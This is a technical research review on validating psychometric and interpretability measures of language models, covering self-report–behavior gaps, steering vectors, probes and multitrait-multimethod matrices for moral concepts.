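In questionnaires, models describe their own behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) is the largest direct test of these descriptions. Earlier tests had mostly used human personality scales, which might not suit language models. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things models do, such as adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors.

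The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. People rated 300 of them for the same five qualities, and three language models acting as judges rated them all. The correlations below are across the 25 models:

| Factor | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with model judges | Human ratings with model judges | Reliability of human ratings |
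|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | .44 |

Self-reports barely predicted what people observed. Noisy ratings can't explain this for guardedness, because people rated it most reliably and agreed well with the model judges. For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the model judges than with people, which is a reason for caution about validating one model's answers with another's.

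Contreras also reports a "multitrait-multimethod matrix" that correlates the five factors with the Big Five personality traits. The largest of its 25 correlations was .53 in absolute value, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With only 25 models, a correlation needed to reach about .59 to remain significant. The table also lacks the same-trait diagonal that is central to Campbell and Fiske's design, because its two questionnaires measure different sets of traits. Both questionnaires also use the same five-point scale.

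In a more useful comparison from the same study, which comes closer to that design, Contreras measured each intended quality with both direct statements and short scenarios offering four possible responses. The models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.067, even though the factor scores from direct statements correlated at least .965 between two halves of the runs. Repeating a format can therefore give very stable scores that another format doesn't reproduce.

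These correlations are across models, not sentences, so a model that describes itself inaccurately might still rate sentences well. The only evidence here from moral questionnaires is indirect. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared tests of sexism, racism and morality with related tasks, such as writing reference letters, and a later study summarizes the relation as weak to negative.

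The later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), found conditions under which self-reports do predict behavior. The researchers asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to play a card game, and then measured the behavior. They varied the prompts and sampling settings to get about 54 observations per model on each task, and ran each task both in the same conversation as the questions and in a separate one.

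| Task | Self-report with behavior, same session | Self-report with behavior, separate sessions | Behavior across the two session types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in a card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Yielding to others' opinions | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Within a single session, the average correlation for the first three tasks was .40, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and behavior. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing. In separate sessions, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

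The last column helps explain the change. For yielding to others' opinions, self-reports were fairly consistent between the two conditions (.59), but behavior was not, apparently because answering the questions first changed what the models did next. For implicit bias, the negative correlation remained, so models that reported stronger intentions to avoid bias showed more bias. Self-reports can therefore be informative about behavior even when they get the direction wrong.

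### Steering self-report and conduct separately

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether one internal direction controls both what a model reports and what it does. They built steering vectors in nine ways for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-reports with two questionnaires and behavior with two games, in which the model turned over cards or pumped up a balloon for reward at the risk of a loss. They counted an effect if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors.

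| Source of the vector | Effects on behavior | Effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers or broad personalities | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Vectors derived from trait descriptions made models describe themselves as risk-takers without making them take more risks. Vectors derived from the models' own choices strongly changed how they played but hardly changed how they described themselves. The third group of vectors seemed to affect both, but much of its effect on behavior came from cues about choosing larger quantities. Removing these and other surface cues left 32 percent of that effect.

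The directions that changed self-report were nearly perpendicular to those that changed behavior. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined one of each with opposite signs, reported and actual risk-taking moved opposite ways in 69 to 89 percent of combinations.

The behavioral vectors may not represent a general willingness to take risks either, since those built from one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other. The study is about risk-taking, and moral judgment could be organized differently. But it gives a good reason to treat self-report and conduct as separate methods.

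### A behavioral column for the matrix

The behavioral measure should use several formats. For each sentence and trait, researchers could ask for two ratings, one with the scale running in each direction, four labeled choices that combine both option orders with both wordings ("fair" and "unfair"), and a one-sentence verdict. With 300 sentences and three traits, these seven questions become 6,300.

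Averaging across formats can reduce the influence of any one of them, as *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does with several equivalent forms of a question. Researchers should inspect the formats separately before averaging, because an average would hide a rating of care that agreed more with a rating of fairness than with a labeled choice about care. Averaging also can't remove influences that all the formats share, such as emotional tone or a general sense of good and bad, which can affect even a model's ratings of grammar and price.

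Researchers should ask each question in a new session. If a model rates care and then fairness in one conversation, its first answer may influence the second and raise the overlap between concepts measured by the same method. Researchers should also use separate sessions when they compare a model's judgments with its conduct.

Researchers also need to measure how reliable each format is, using both reworded questions and exact repeats, because noise in a format lowers its correlations with every other method.

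Conduct should have its own column, measured with scenarios in which the model can perform or avoid the act it judged. A text-based model has no obvious way to perform some acts, such as beating a neighbor, so this column may cover only part of the test set. In that case, researchers should compute the other columns' correlations on only the sentences it covers before comparing them with conduct.

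## Computing the matrix: what is correlated with what, and how reliably

Each method scores every test sentence on each trait. The scores form a table with one row per sentence and one column for each pairing of trait and method, so three traits and five methods make 15 columns. Each entry in the matrix is the correlation between two columns, so its meaning depends on what the rows are.

### Sentences or models as rows

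When the rows are sentences and all the scores come from one model, the correlation between a care probe and care ratings shows whether the two methods rank the sentences similarly. When the rows are models, each model has one score per column, such as its average care rating, and the correlation shows whether the two methods rank the models similarly. Contreras used models as rows to compare self-reports with observed behavior.

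Probe scores and ratings can agree across sentences within each model without agreeing across models. Suppose model A rates every sentence two points higher than model B does, but their average probe scores are the same. The two measures could still order the sentences identically within each model. A claim about how one model represents care therefore needs correlations computed with sentences as rows.

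Using models as rows also requires many models. A correlation of .60 across 300 unrelated sentences has a 95 percent confidence interval of about .52 to .67. Across 25 models, the interval is about .27 to .80. Models from the same developer are also not fully independent cases.

A model's average score can also depend heavily on how researchers built the measure. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Each direction was the difference of means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six of each, combined them into 36 pairs, and recorded how well each pair's direction separated test items from ordinary requests in four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation between this separation and the logarithm of model size ranged from −.99 to .94 across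 pairs. Correlations based on four models could be noise, but each pair gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test items.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 percent of the variance in these scores. Adding test items would barely make the models' ranking more reliable, because the ranking changed with the prompt. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would require about nine prompt pairs, even if the models differ as much as published results imply.

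Researchers sometimes correlate across traits instead. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological traits, once from word lists and once from patterns that a language model extracted. Across posts, the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average, and correlations between different traits were similarly low. But within each post, the 26 scores from one method correlated with the 26 from the other at .71 on average.

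Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same traits on different scales, but a simple difference of scale cannot explain the .06, because it would not change a correlation. More probably, both methods give almost every post a similar profile, for instance high on benevolence and low on gambling. Two such profiles correlate strongly even if neither method distinguishes one post from another. A moral matrix computed this way could show high agreement merely because both methods score care above sanctity on most sentences.

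### Subtracting each row's average

A correlation already subtracts each column's average. Researchers can also center each row by subtracting its average, which can change the result completely.

The clearest example is *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026), a study of depression interviews. Five language-model procedures judged whether an interview contained enough information to assess each of nine symptoms, such as disturbed sleep. The rows were 560 people, some of them simulated. *EVIDIAL* also analyzed a newer panel of three language-model judges.

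| | Same symptom, different judges | Different symptoms, same judge |
|---|---|---|
| Five procedures, original scores | .738 | .309 |
| Five procedures, centered | .620 | −.069 |
| Three newer judges, original scores | .514 | .235 |
| Three newer judges, centered | .360 | −.025 |

Some interviews probably cover every symptom and others hardly any, which would make judgments about different symptoms correlate. Centering removes this shared variation. The original figure of .309 also depends on the mix of interviews, since it was .512 among the Chinese interviews and .054 among the English ones.

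Centered scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one symptom has to come with lower scores on others. The negative value therefore doesn't mean that information about one symptom makes information about another less likely. If *k* unrelated scores have equal variance, subtracting their average makes them correlate at −1/(*k* − 1), which is −.125 for nine scores. The observed −.069 is slightly higher.

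The effect is much stronger in a small matrix. With three traits of equal variance, centering within each method always gives an average same-method overlap of −.50, whatever the data. Applied to the averages of the failing matrix in the second section, it gives:

| | Original | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| Same-trait agreement | .60 | .40 |
| Same-method overlap | .75 | −.50 |
| Baseline | .50 | −.20 |

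Centering the scores makes the matrix pass the strict criterion easily, but it does not improve the probes or ratings. Researchers should therefore apply that criterion to uncentered scores.

Centering is still useful for the narrower question of whether two methods agree that a sentence involves care *more than* it involves the other concerns. The centered agreement of .40 suggests that they do to some extent. But centering removes whatever raises all the scores together. That could be distress, which is a nuisance, or a general sense of wrongness, which is most of what the foundations have in common according to the theory of dyadic morality.

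### Score correlation and cosine

Researchers often compare probes and reading vectors by the cosine between their directions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of probe this way and treats cosines well below 1 as a sign of genuinely different directions. However, the matrix correlates scores, and different directions can still give nearly identical scores.

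For directions *w*₁ and *w*₂, the scores of a hidden state *h* are *w*₁ · *h* and *w*₂ · *h*. Let Σ now be the covariance matrix of the hidden states over all the test items, and not only within each class as in the section on probes. The covariance of the two scores is *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂, so their correlation is

*r* = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)

If the hidden states vary equally in every direction, this is the same as the cosine. Otherwise the two can differ as much as possible. Take a hidden state with two uncorrelated numbers whose variances are 100 and 1, and let *w*₁ = (.6, .8) and *w*₂ = (.8, −.6):

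- The cosine is .6 × .8 − .8 × .6 = 0.
- The covariance of the scores is 100 × .48 − 1 × .48 = 47.52.
- The variances of the scores are 36 + .64 = 36.64 and 64 + .36 = 64.36.
- The correlation is 47.52 / √(36.64 × 64.36) = .98.

The directions are perpendicular, yet they put the items in almost the same order because nearly all the variation is in the first number, which both weight positively. Conversely, if the first number has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 100, the directions (.995, .1) and (.995, −.1) have a cosine of .98 but give almost uncorrelated scores.

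Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, also found that variation in real hidden states was concentrated in a few dimensions, fewer than 100 of 8,192 in their data. They trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones in several domains, including ethical judgments from ETHICS, and tested each probe on the other domains. The score correlation between two probes, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine, explained 98 percent of the variance in how well a probe worked in a new domain, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether the probe transferred almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to facts about the world) or poorly (0.60 from flattering lies to definitions).

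Part of the 98 percent follows from the setup. The probe trained on the test domain was nearly perfect there, so another probe's accuracy in that domain depends largely on how closely its scores follow that probe's scores. But this dependence also makes the score correlation the right coefficient here, because the matrix is meant to show whether two measures give the same results on the same items.

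*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a "whitened cosine", which resembles the score correlation but replaces Σ with its inverse. For the two directions in the example, the whitened cosine is −.98, while the score correlation is .98. If the directions are differences of means, the whitened cosine is the correlation between the scores of the Fisher classifiers built from them, not between the scores of the directions themselves.

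Scoring the items with both measures and correlating the scores gives the correlation without calculating Σ. This also works for measures that have no single direction, such as ratings and sums of SAE features. Scores are easier to compare between models than directions are. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) points out that separately trained networks may use different coordinates, so a cosine between their directions may be meaningless. If the same rotation turns one network's hidden states and direction into the other's, their scores are identical.

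A high correlation between scores can still be misleading. If the first number in the example tracks sentence length, the .98 mostly reflects length. In Ying and colleagues' data, true and false statements were mixed along the directions with the most variation, so that variation mainly reflected something other than truth.

Suppose every score has a variance of 1, and a nuisance unrelated to the traits adds the same extra variance *v* to all of them. Each correlation *r* then becomes

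(*r* + *v*) / (1 + *v*)

With *v* = 1, the averages of the passing matrix change from .60, .35 and .25 to .80, .675 and .625. Every entry rises, and the margin between same-trait agreement and same-method overlap shrinks from .25 to .125. A researcher who looked only at same-trait agreement would think the measures had improved.

Keeping the nuisance constant, for example by using only ten-word sentences, prevents this. Balancing the test sentences doesn't, because it makes the nuisance unrelated to the traits but leaves it just as variable. Researchers can also predict each score from the nuisance and correlate what is left over. This adjustment is safe for sentence length, but for distress it may remove part of the trait, so they should report the matrix both with and without it.

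### What counts as repeating a measurement

Researchers could estimate reliability by repeating a measurement with new training texts or a different random seed, prompt, persona or language. The results can be very different.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, including several based on moral foundations, and used differences of means as directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports a similar test on pleased and annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba. The researchers repeatedly split the topics into two halves, built a direction from each half and compared the two directions. The next table compares these results with Noël's.

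| What changed | Concept | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Task texts, with the same prompt pair | Being tested | .9995 |
| Prompt pair | Being tested | .37 |
| Stories, 8 on each side | 1,036 pairs of opposites | .39–.47 |
| Stories, 128 on each side | The same | .91–.93 |
| Stories, two halves of 1,000 on each side | The same | .994–.995 |
| Text placed around the same stories | The same | .92–.97 |
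| Topics, in English | Pleased or annoyed | .74–.87 |
| Topics, in Hausa | The same | .59–.76 |
| Topics, in Yoruba | The same | .10–.40 |

Repeating a measurement with too little variation can exaggerate its reliability, as Noël's .9995 shows. Noël used the same two prompts around every task text, so a single task was enough to recover almost the same direction. Other wordings of the same contrast gave directions about 68 degrees apart.

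Scherbakov and colleagues found that the surrounding text hardly mattered, probably because it was the same for both stories in a pair and canceled out of the difference. Noël contrasted the prompts themselves. A moral direction built from stories about kind and cruel acts should therefore depend little on the surrounding text, but it could depend heavily on the prompt's wording if it is built by telling the model to be kind or cruel.

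Accuracy is a poor measure of a direction's stability. Directions computed from eight stories on each side had median AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93 on new stories, even though the cosines between independent repeats were below 0.50. In Yoruba, one model's directions agreed at only 0.10, but a probe at the same layer classified 62.5 percent of messages correctly.

Low cosines between directions don't always mean unreliable scores. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, seven types of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. The reliabilities in the matrix should therefore be correlations between scores, not cosines.

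High reliability doesn't show that a measure is valid. In one model reading Yoruba, the layer with the most stable direction had an agreement of .943, but that direction was nearly identical to a direction for sentence length (absolute cosine .997). The study therefore excluded layers where this absolute cosine was .15 or more.

The effects of the random seed and the training sample should be checked separately, and a full repeat should change both. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures the effect of the sample by drawing five sets of 24 training examples with the seed fixed. Hiramatsu and colleagues changed the seed and found broadly the same kinds of concept, though the number of concepts and their level of detail varied.

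Training two traits' probes on the same neutral sentences can also give their directions shared sampling error, which is another reason to use different sentences for each. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) avoids this by comparing concept vectors only when they come from different random comparison sets. Researchers could similarly correlate care scores from a probe trained on one half of the data with fairness scores from a probe trained on the other half.

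Changing the persona is harder to treat as a repeat because it can change the trait itself. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose. Its predictions correlated at .87 with the model's preferences on new tasks. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the persona's preferences correlated at −.15 with the model's usual ones, but the same probe's predictions still correlated at .24 with the persona's preferences. On average, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones by default, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona.

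The fall from .87 to .24 therefore partly reflects a real change in preferences, not only a loss of reliability. A measure of the model's current preferences should follow such a change, while a measure of whether an act harms someone should stay the same. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait differed between personas, and that these differences affected how well probes worked. The safest course is to compute a separate matrix for each persona.

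Each language should probably have its own matrix too. Scherbakov and colleagues' directions had median AUROCs of at least 0.997 in a language left out of training, but all the stories were produced by the same procedure. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* leaves the transfer of moral steering vectors between languages to future research.

### Correcting for unreliability

Random error lowers correlations, so psychologists often estimate what a correlation would be if both measures were perfectly reliable. With reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂,

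corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

If reliability is estimated from the correlation *r* between two halves of the data, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), first converts that correlation to a reliability for the full data set. A correlation of .60 between halves becomes a reliability of .75.

The correction is most useful for checking whether noise could explain a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports how irrelevant text changed eight models' answers to individual questions. On one knowledge test, each model's pattern of changes had a reliability of at least .75, so noise could have reduced the correlations between models by at most a quarter. The observed correlations were near zero, so the text really did affect different questions in different models.

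Correcting for unreliability can also make comparisons within a matrix fairer. In the second section, noisy ratings reduced the average same-trait agreement from .60 to .42, close to the probes' overlap of .36. Correcting both figures gives about .86 and .51, which restores a clear margin.

The corrected correlation depends on which reliability estimates researchers use. If Noël's figures were treated as reliabilities, .9995 would leave a correlation almost unchanged, while .37 for both measures would multiply it by 2.7. This comparison is only rough, because the figures are cosines and not reliabilities of scores. Reliability estimates that are too low can produce an impossible correlation above 1. For example, an observed correlation of .45 with reliabilities of .30 and .50 becomes 1.16.

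The formula also assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. The study of English, Hausa and Yoruba used it to estimate how closely directions from different versions of the texts should agree. In all 15 comparisons, directions from Hausa and Yoruba messages translated into English and back agreed with the directions from the original messages more closely than the formula predicted, because the translations shared the original messages' peculiarities. The formula would likewise exaggerate the agreement between two moral measures built from the same sentences.

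Correcting for unreliability also doesn't remove method variance, because method variance counts as part of reliability. In the failing matrix, the correction raises same-trait agreement from .60 to .71 and same-method overlap from .75 to .88, so the matrix still fails. Researchers should report the uncorrected matrix first and the corrected one beside it, including the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

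### Testing the difference

The strict criterion compares two correlations, so the test should give an interval for their difference. A suitable procedure would be:

1. Build the measures on separate texts. Choose layers, tokens, SAE features and answer formats there too, and fix them before scoring any test sentence.
2. Score the held-out test sentences with every measure, and again with a second version of each measure built from fresh data.
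3. Compute the matrix across sentences from uncentered scores, with the second versions supplying the reliabilities.
4. For each trait, subtract each relevant same-method overlap from the same-trait agreement.
5. Draw whole families of related sentences at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many families as the original. Recompute all the differences, and repeat this several thousand times.
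6. Take the middle 95 percent of the results for each difference as its interval.

Step 1 excludes the test sentences from every choice, and there are many choices, since Reblitz-Richardson's six foundations and 16 layers alone give 96 directions per model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) takes the same approach to steering, choosing the layer using only validation data and fixing it before the final evaluation.

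The interval has to be for the difference itself because the two correlations share a column of scores and come from the same sentences, so their errors are related. In the passing matrix, the average difference is .60 − .35 = .25. A standard large-sample formula for normally distributed scores gives these 95 percent intervals:

| Rows | Interval for the difference of .25 |
|---|---|
| 300 unrelated sentences | .14 to .36 |
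| 75 unrelated sentences | .02 to .48 |
| 25 models | −.15 to .65 |

If the 300 sentences consist of 75 families of four near copies, like the four sentences about soup, the true uncertainty is closer to the value in the middle row. Resampling individual sentences would underestimate it.

Resampling families works only if there are enough of them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stricter version that first resamples sentence templates and then the items within each template. Because it had only three or four groups of templates, it also reports ordinary item-level intervals. A moral test set should have dozens of families, and preferably more.

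With three traits and two methods, there are 12 differences to test, four for each trait. A trait clearly passes if all four of its intervals lie above zero and clearly fails if any lies below zero. If an interval includes zero, that comparison is inconclusive, and the researchers need more families or more reliable measures.

Even a narrow interval covers only the chance involved in choosing sentences. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its own intervals, which come from resampling items, don't show what would happen with other models, datasets or families of prompts. Results can also change with how the data are divided. In the study of English, Hausa and Yoruba, one model's agreement in Yoruba ranged from −.12 to .28 depending on which topics were set aside for choosing the layer. Researchers should therefore repeat the whole procedure with newly written training texts,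 reworded rating questions and at least a few other models, and report every result.

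## Studies that measured several moral concepts by several methods

A limited literature search on December 6, 2026, found no complete matrix of moral concepts across methods of extracting them from a language model, though a wider search could find one. It returned only the two matrices from the previous section, which cover depression symptoms (Xu and colleagues) and psychological traits in Reddit posts (Harry and colleagues). Neither study used hidden states, and Xu and colleagues warn that their correlations do not confirm construct validity.

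Four studies from 2026 come fairly close to a full multitrait-multimethod test. Each measures at least two concepts in at least two ways and so fills part of the matrix.

### Five foundations in 14 models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* uses the most methods of the four studies. The researchers had GPT-5-mini expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, plus about 200 on violations of ordinary social norms. Each foundation's vector is the difference of means between its scenarios and the social-norm ones.

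They first compared these vectors with human labels on Reddit posts. In the seven models without instruction training, posts labeled as about authority scored a median of 0.39 standard deviations higher on the authority vector than posts in the social-norm comparison group. For loyalty, the gap was 0.25. If the groups were the same size, these gaps would correspond to correlations of about .19 and .12 between vector scores and labels. This same-trait agreement is low, even though the researchers used the layer with the clearest separation for each foundation and kept only posts with high-confidence labels.

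Low values can still meet Campbell and Fiske's second criterion if the baseline is lower. Checking this would require scoring the authority posts on the other four vectors as well. The methods section describes a table of these scores, but the appendix instead reports the distances between pairs of foundations discussed in the section on choosing concepts. These distances are a rough substitute for same-method overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance was 0.07 between loyalty and authority, and 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Assuming normal distributions, a vector contrasting the two foundations in a pair would put one post from each in the right order about 52 percent of the time for the first pair and 72 percent for the second.

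In the study's main test, the researchers steered the model by adding or subtracting each foundation's vector while it answered the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scaled the vector to 5, 10 or 20 percent of the length of a typical hidden state, then plotted the model's score for that foundation against the steering strength. They called the relationship near-linear if a straight line explained at least 90 percent of the variance and sloped significantly upward. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, at least one layer met this standard.

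This is weaker evidence than it looks. Steering weakly with almost any vector changes the output roughly in proportion to the steering strength, so almost any vector would give a straight line, and about half would give one that slopes upward. If a model's layers amounted to only five independent attempts, a random vector would give an upward slope in at least one of them 97 percent of the time (1 − 1/2⁵), the same percentage as 68 of 70. The foundation vectors may well do better than random ones, but the researchers did not steer with random vectors for comparison.

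The size of the effect would be more informative, and it varied greatly. For Mistral-7B, the reported slope was 2.62 with instruction training and 0.13 without it, and both could count toward the 68. At the strongest push, these slopes amount to changes of 0.52 points and less than 0.03 points, respectively, on a five-point scale.

The larger gap is that the researchers report how the care vector changed care scores, but not how it changed fairness or loyalty scores. Their table shows only each vector's effect on its own concept. A vector that made the model choose higher numbers on every question would produce the same results.

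The appendices contain one partial check, in which the researchers built a vector pointing from authority to care and tested it on a questionnaire about the basic values in Shalom Schwartz's theory. Steering toward care should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. Across these four values and two broader groupings, the shift had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, compared with 42 expected by chance. A general drift toward higher ratings can't explain this, because the researchers first subtracted each model's average rating. But the 84 cases are not independent, since one grouping is the average of universalism and benevolence. The results also varied by model, with four models showing every predicted sign, including the one for political ideology, and Mistral-7B without instruction training showing none. The check covers only one of the ten pairs of foundations.

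### Features chosen to resemble the vectors

The same researchers steered four models with SAE features. For each foundation, they took the ten features whose decoder directions had the highest cosine similarity with the foundation's vector, scaled these directions to equal length and added them. In 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation, this sum changed the questionnaire score more than the foundation's vector did.

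Choosing features this way guarantees some agreement between the features and the vector. Suppose ten unit-length features each have a cosine of only 0.2 with the vector and are otherwise orthogonal to each other. Their components along the vector add up to 10 × 0.2 = 2, and their sum has a length of √(10 + 90 × 0.04) = 3.69. The cosine between the sum and the vector is 2/3.69 = 0.54, so steering with the features partly repeats steering with the vector.

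The selection rule does not explain why the features had *larger* effects, though. If only the part they share with the vector mattered, the sum in this example would have about half the vector's effect at the same layer and strength. The rest of the effect must come from other parts of the features or from the layer, since each method used its own best layer. The features may also have disturbed the model more. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest feature steering lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for vector steering of the same strength.

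The features' descriptions are another reason for caution. GPT-5.1 described the features based on texts that activated them, and none of its descriptions confidently linked a feature to loyalty. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ten features chosen for loyalty changed the loyalty score. The researchers attribute the missing loyalty descriptions to their limited sample of texts. Another possible explanation is that the features change answers about loyalty without representing it. One "authority" feature, for example, responds to job titles such as "assistant professor".

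### Moral vectors in English and Chinese

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined off-target effects. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 4,208 English and 11,014 Chinese examples based on words from two moral dictionaries. The examples come in pairs that share an opening, such as a scene at an animal shelter, but one ends in a virtuous act and the other in a vicious one. Humans did not check the examples on a large scale.

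Hu and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.1 to sort the examples into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations. The probe was 65.6 percent accurate on English at its best layer, compared with 10 percent by chance. It often confused authority with loyalty. They also computed a difference-of-means vector for each foundation, pointing from its vice examples to its virtue examples.

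They then added each vector to the hidden states and recorded how the probe's ten probabilities changed. The care vector raised the probability of care-virtue by 0.113 and lowered that of care-vice by 0.118. The sanctity vector raised sanctity-virtue by 0.313 and lowered sanctity-vice by 0.188. But the fairness and loyalty vectors also raised authority-virtue, and all five vectors lowered sanctity-vice. Hu and colleagues take the drop in sanctity-vice to mean that virtue requires distance from degradation. A simpler explanation is that all five vectors contain the same general difference between good and bad.

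This experiment covers both same-trait agreement and the baseline, which makes it the most complete of the four for moral foundations. However, the probe and the vectors come from the same collection of examples, so they probably share its confounds. The comparison may not involve the model's own processing either. If the probe reads the layer where the vector *V* is added, adding 2*V* raises its raw score for a class by

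2(*w* · *V*)

where *w* is the probe's direction for that class. The increase is the same for every text and occurs before any later layer runs. The experiment would then compare two sets of directions without showing whether the model uses either.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether the steered model's continuations were virtuous, vicious or neutral. The share of virtuous continuations rose from 65 to 92 percent with the care vector and from 36 to 76 percent with the fairness vector. With the loyalty vector it rose from 58 to only 61 percent, though it reached 69 percent at half that strength. The paper's claim that virtuous responses passed 85 percent across foundations is therefore wrong for fairness and loyalty. These results pair each vector only with its own foundation, so a single vector for "good" might have done as well in all five cases.

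A further test makes that possibility more plausible. Hu and colleagues inserted the vectors into a prompt and asked the model to name the moral keyword or ethical principle they represented. The model answered "justice" for both fairness and authority. For sanctity, it described doing good and avoiding harm, which is closer to care. These answers mostly don't distinguish the foundations, though Hu and colleagues treat them as confirmation that the vectors encode their intended foundations. The question also asked for a moral concept, so the model would probably have given a moral name even to an irrelevant vector.

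The two languages can also serve as two methods. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes in English and Chinese and tested each on the other language. Care probes trained on Chinese were about 28 percentage points more accurate on English than those trained on English were on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, the English probe transferred better, by about 30 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese concept of care is broader because it includes the Confucian ideal of *ren*, or benevolence.

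The examples could also cause this asymmetry. The two dictionaries define the foundations differently, and the Chinese one classes refusing bribes as loyalty, which an English speaker might call fairness. There were also 2.6 times as many Chinese examples. Accuracy also depends on where a probe sets the boundary between "yes" and "no", and that boundary may not suit another language even if the probe ranks that language's sentences correctly. Scoring one set of translated sentences with both probes and correlating the scores would avoid the boundary problem and give a correlation suitable for the matrix.

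### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* compares moral value with grammatical correctness and price, two traits that have trusted standards. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They made four versions of each sentence with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and four more that mention a background object at different prices, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. In the first set, people's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only .05. Moral value and actual price also correlated at .05 in the second set.

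The models rated the sentences for morality and for grammar or price on a scale from −10 to 10. Together with the human ratings and actual prices, these ratings form a small matrix. In Qwen2.5 7B, moral ratings correlated .97 with human ratings. But price ratings correlated .73 with the model's moral ratings and only .24 with actual prices (.30 in the paper's tables), so they fail the strict criterion badly. The model's ratings of an object's price depended mostly on whether the person in the sentence had behaved well.

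Moral content affected the ratings of grammar and price, but the moral ratings were unrelated to grammar or price. The effect was smaller for grammar than for price, but sometimes noticeable. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about paying for clean water.

Many newer or larger models did not make this error:

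| Model | Price ratings with actual price | Price ratings with own moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | .03 | .89 | .80 | .41 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .15 | .89 | .81 | .39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .30 | .73 | .72 | .45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | .56 | .57 | .84 | .37 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .61 | .46 | .96 | .09 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .87 | .04 | .95 | .08 |
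| GPT-OSS 120B | .92 | −.03 | .96 | .07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .94 | .00 | .98 | .06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .96 | −.01 | .96 | .09 |

Price ratings correlated more strongly with moral ratings than with actual prices in 11 of the 34 language models, though in one of them the difference was only .01. The largest GPT-5.4 model also rated prices accurately (.95). The strength of the effect was almost unrelated to a model's number of parameters. A model can also judge prices badly without confusing the two traits. For example, GPT-4o mini's price ratings correlated only .48 with actual prices, but .00 with its moral ratings.

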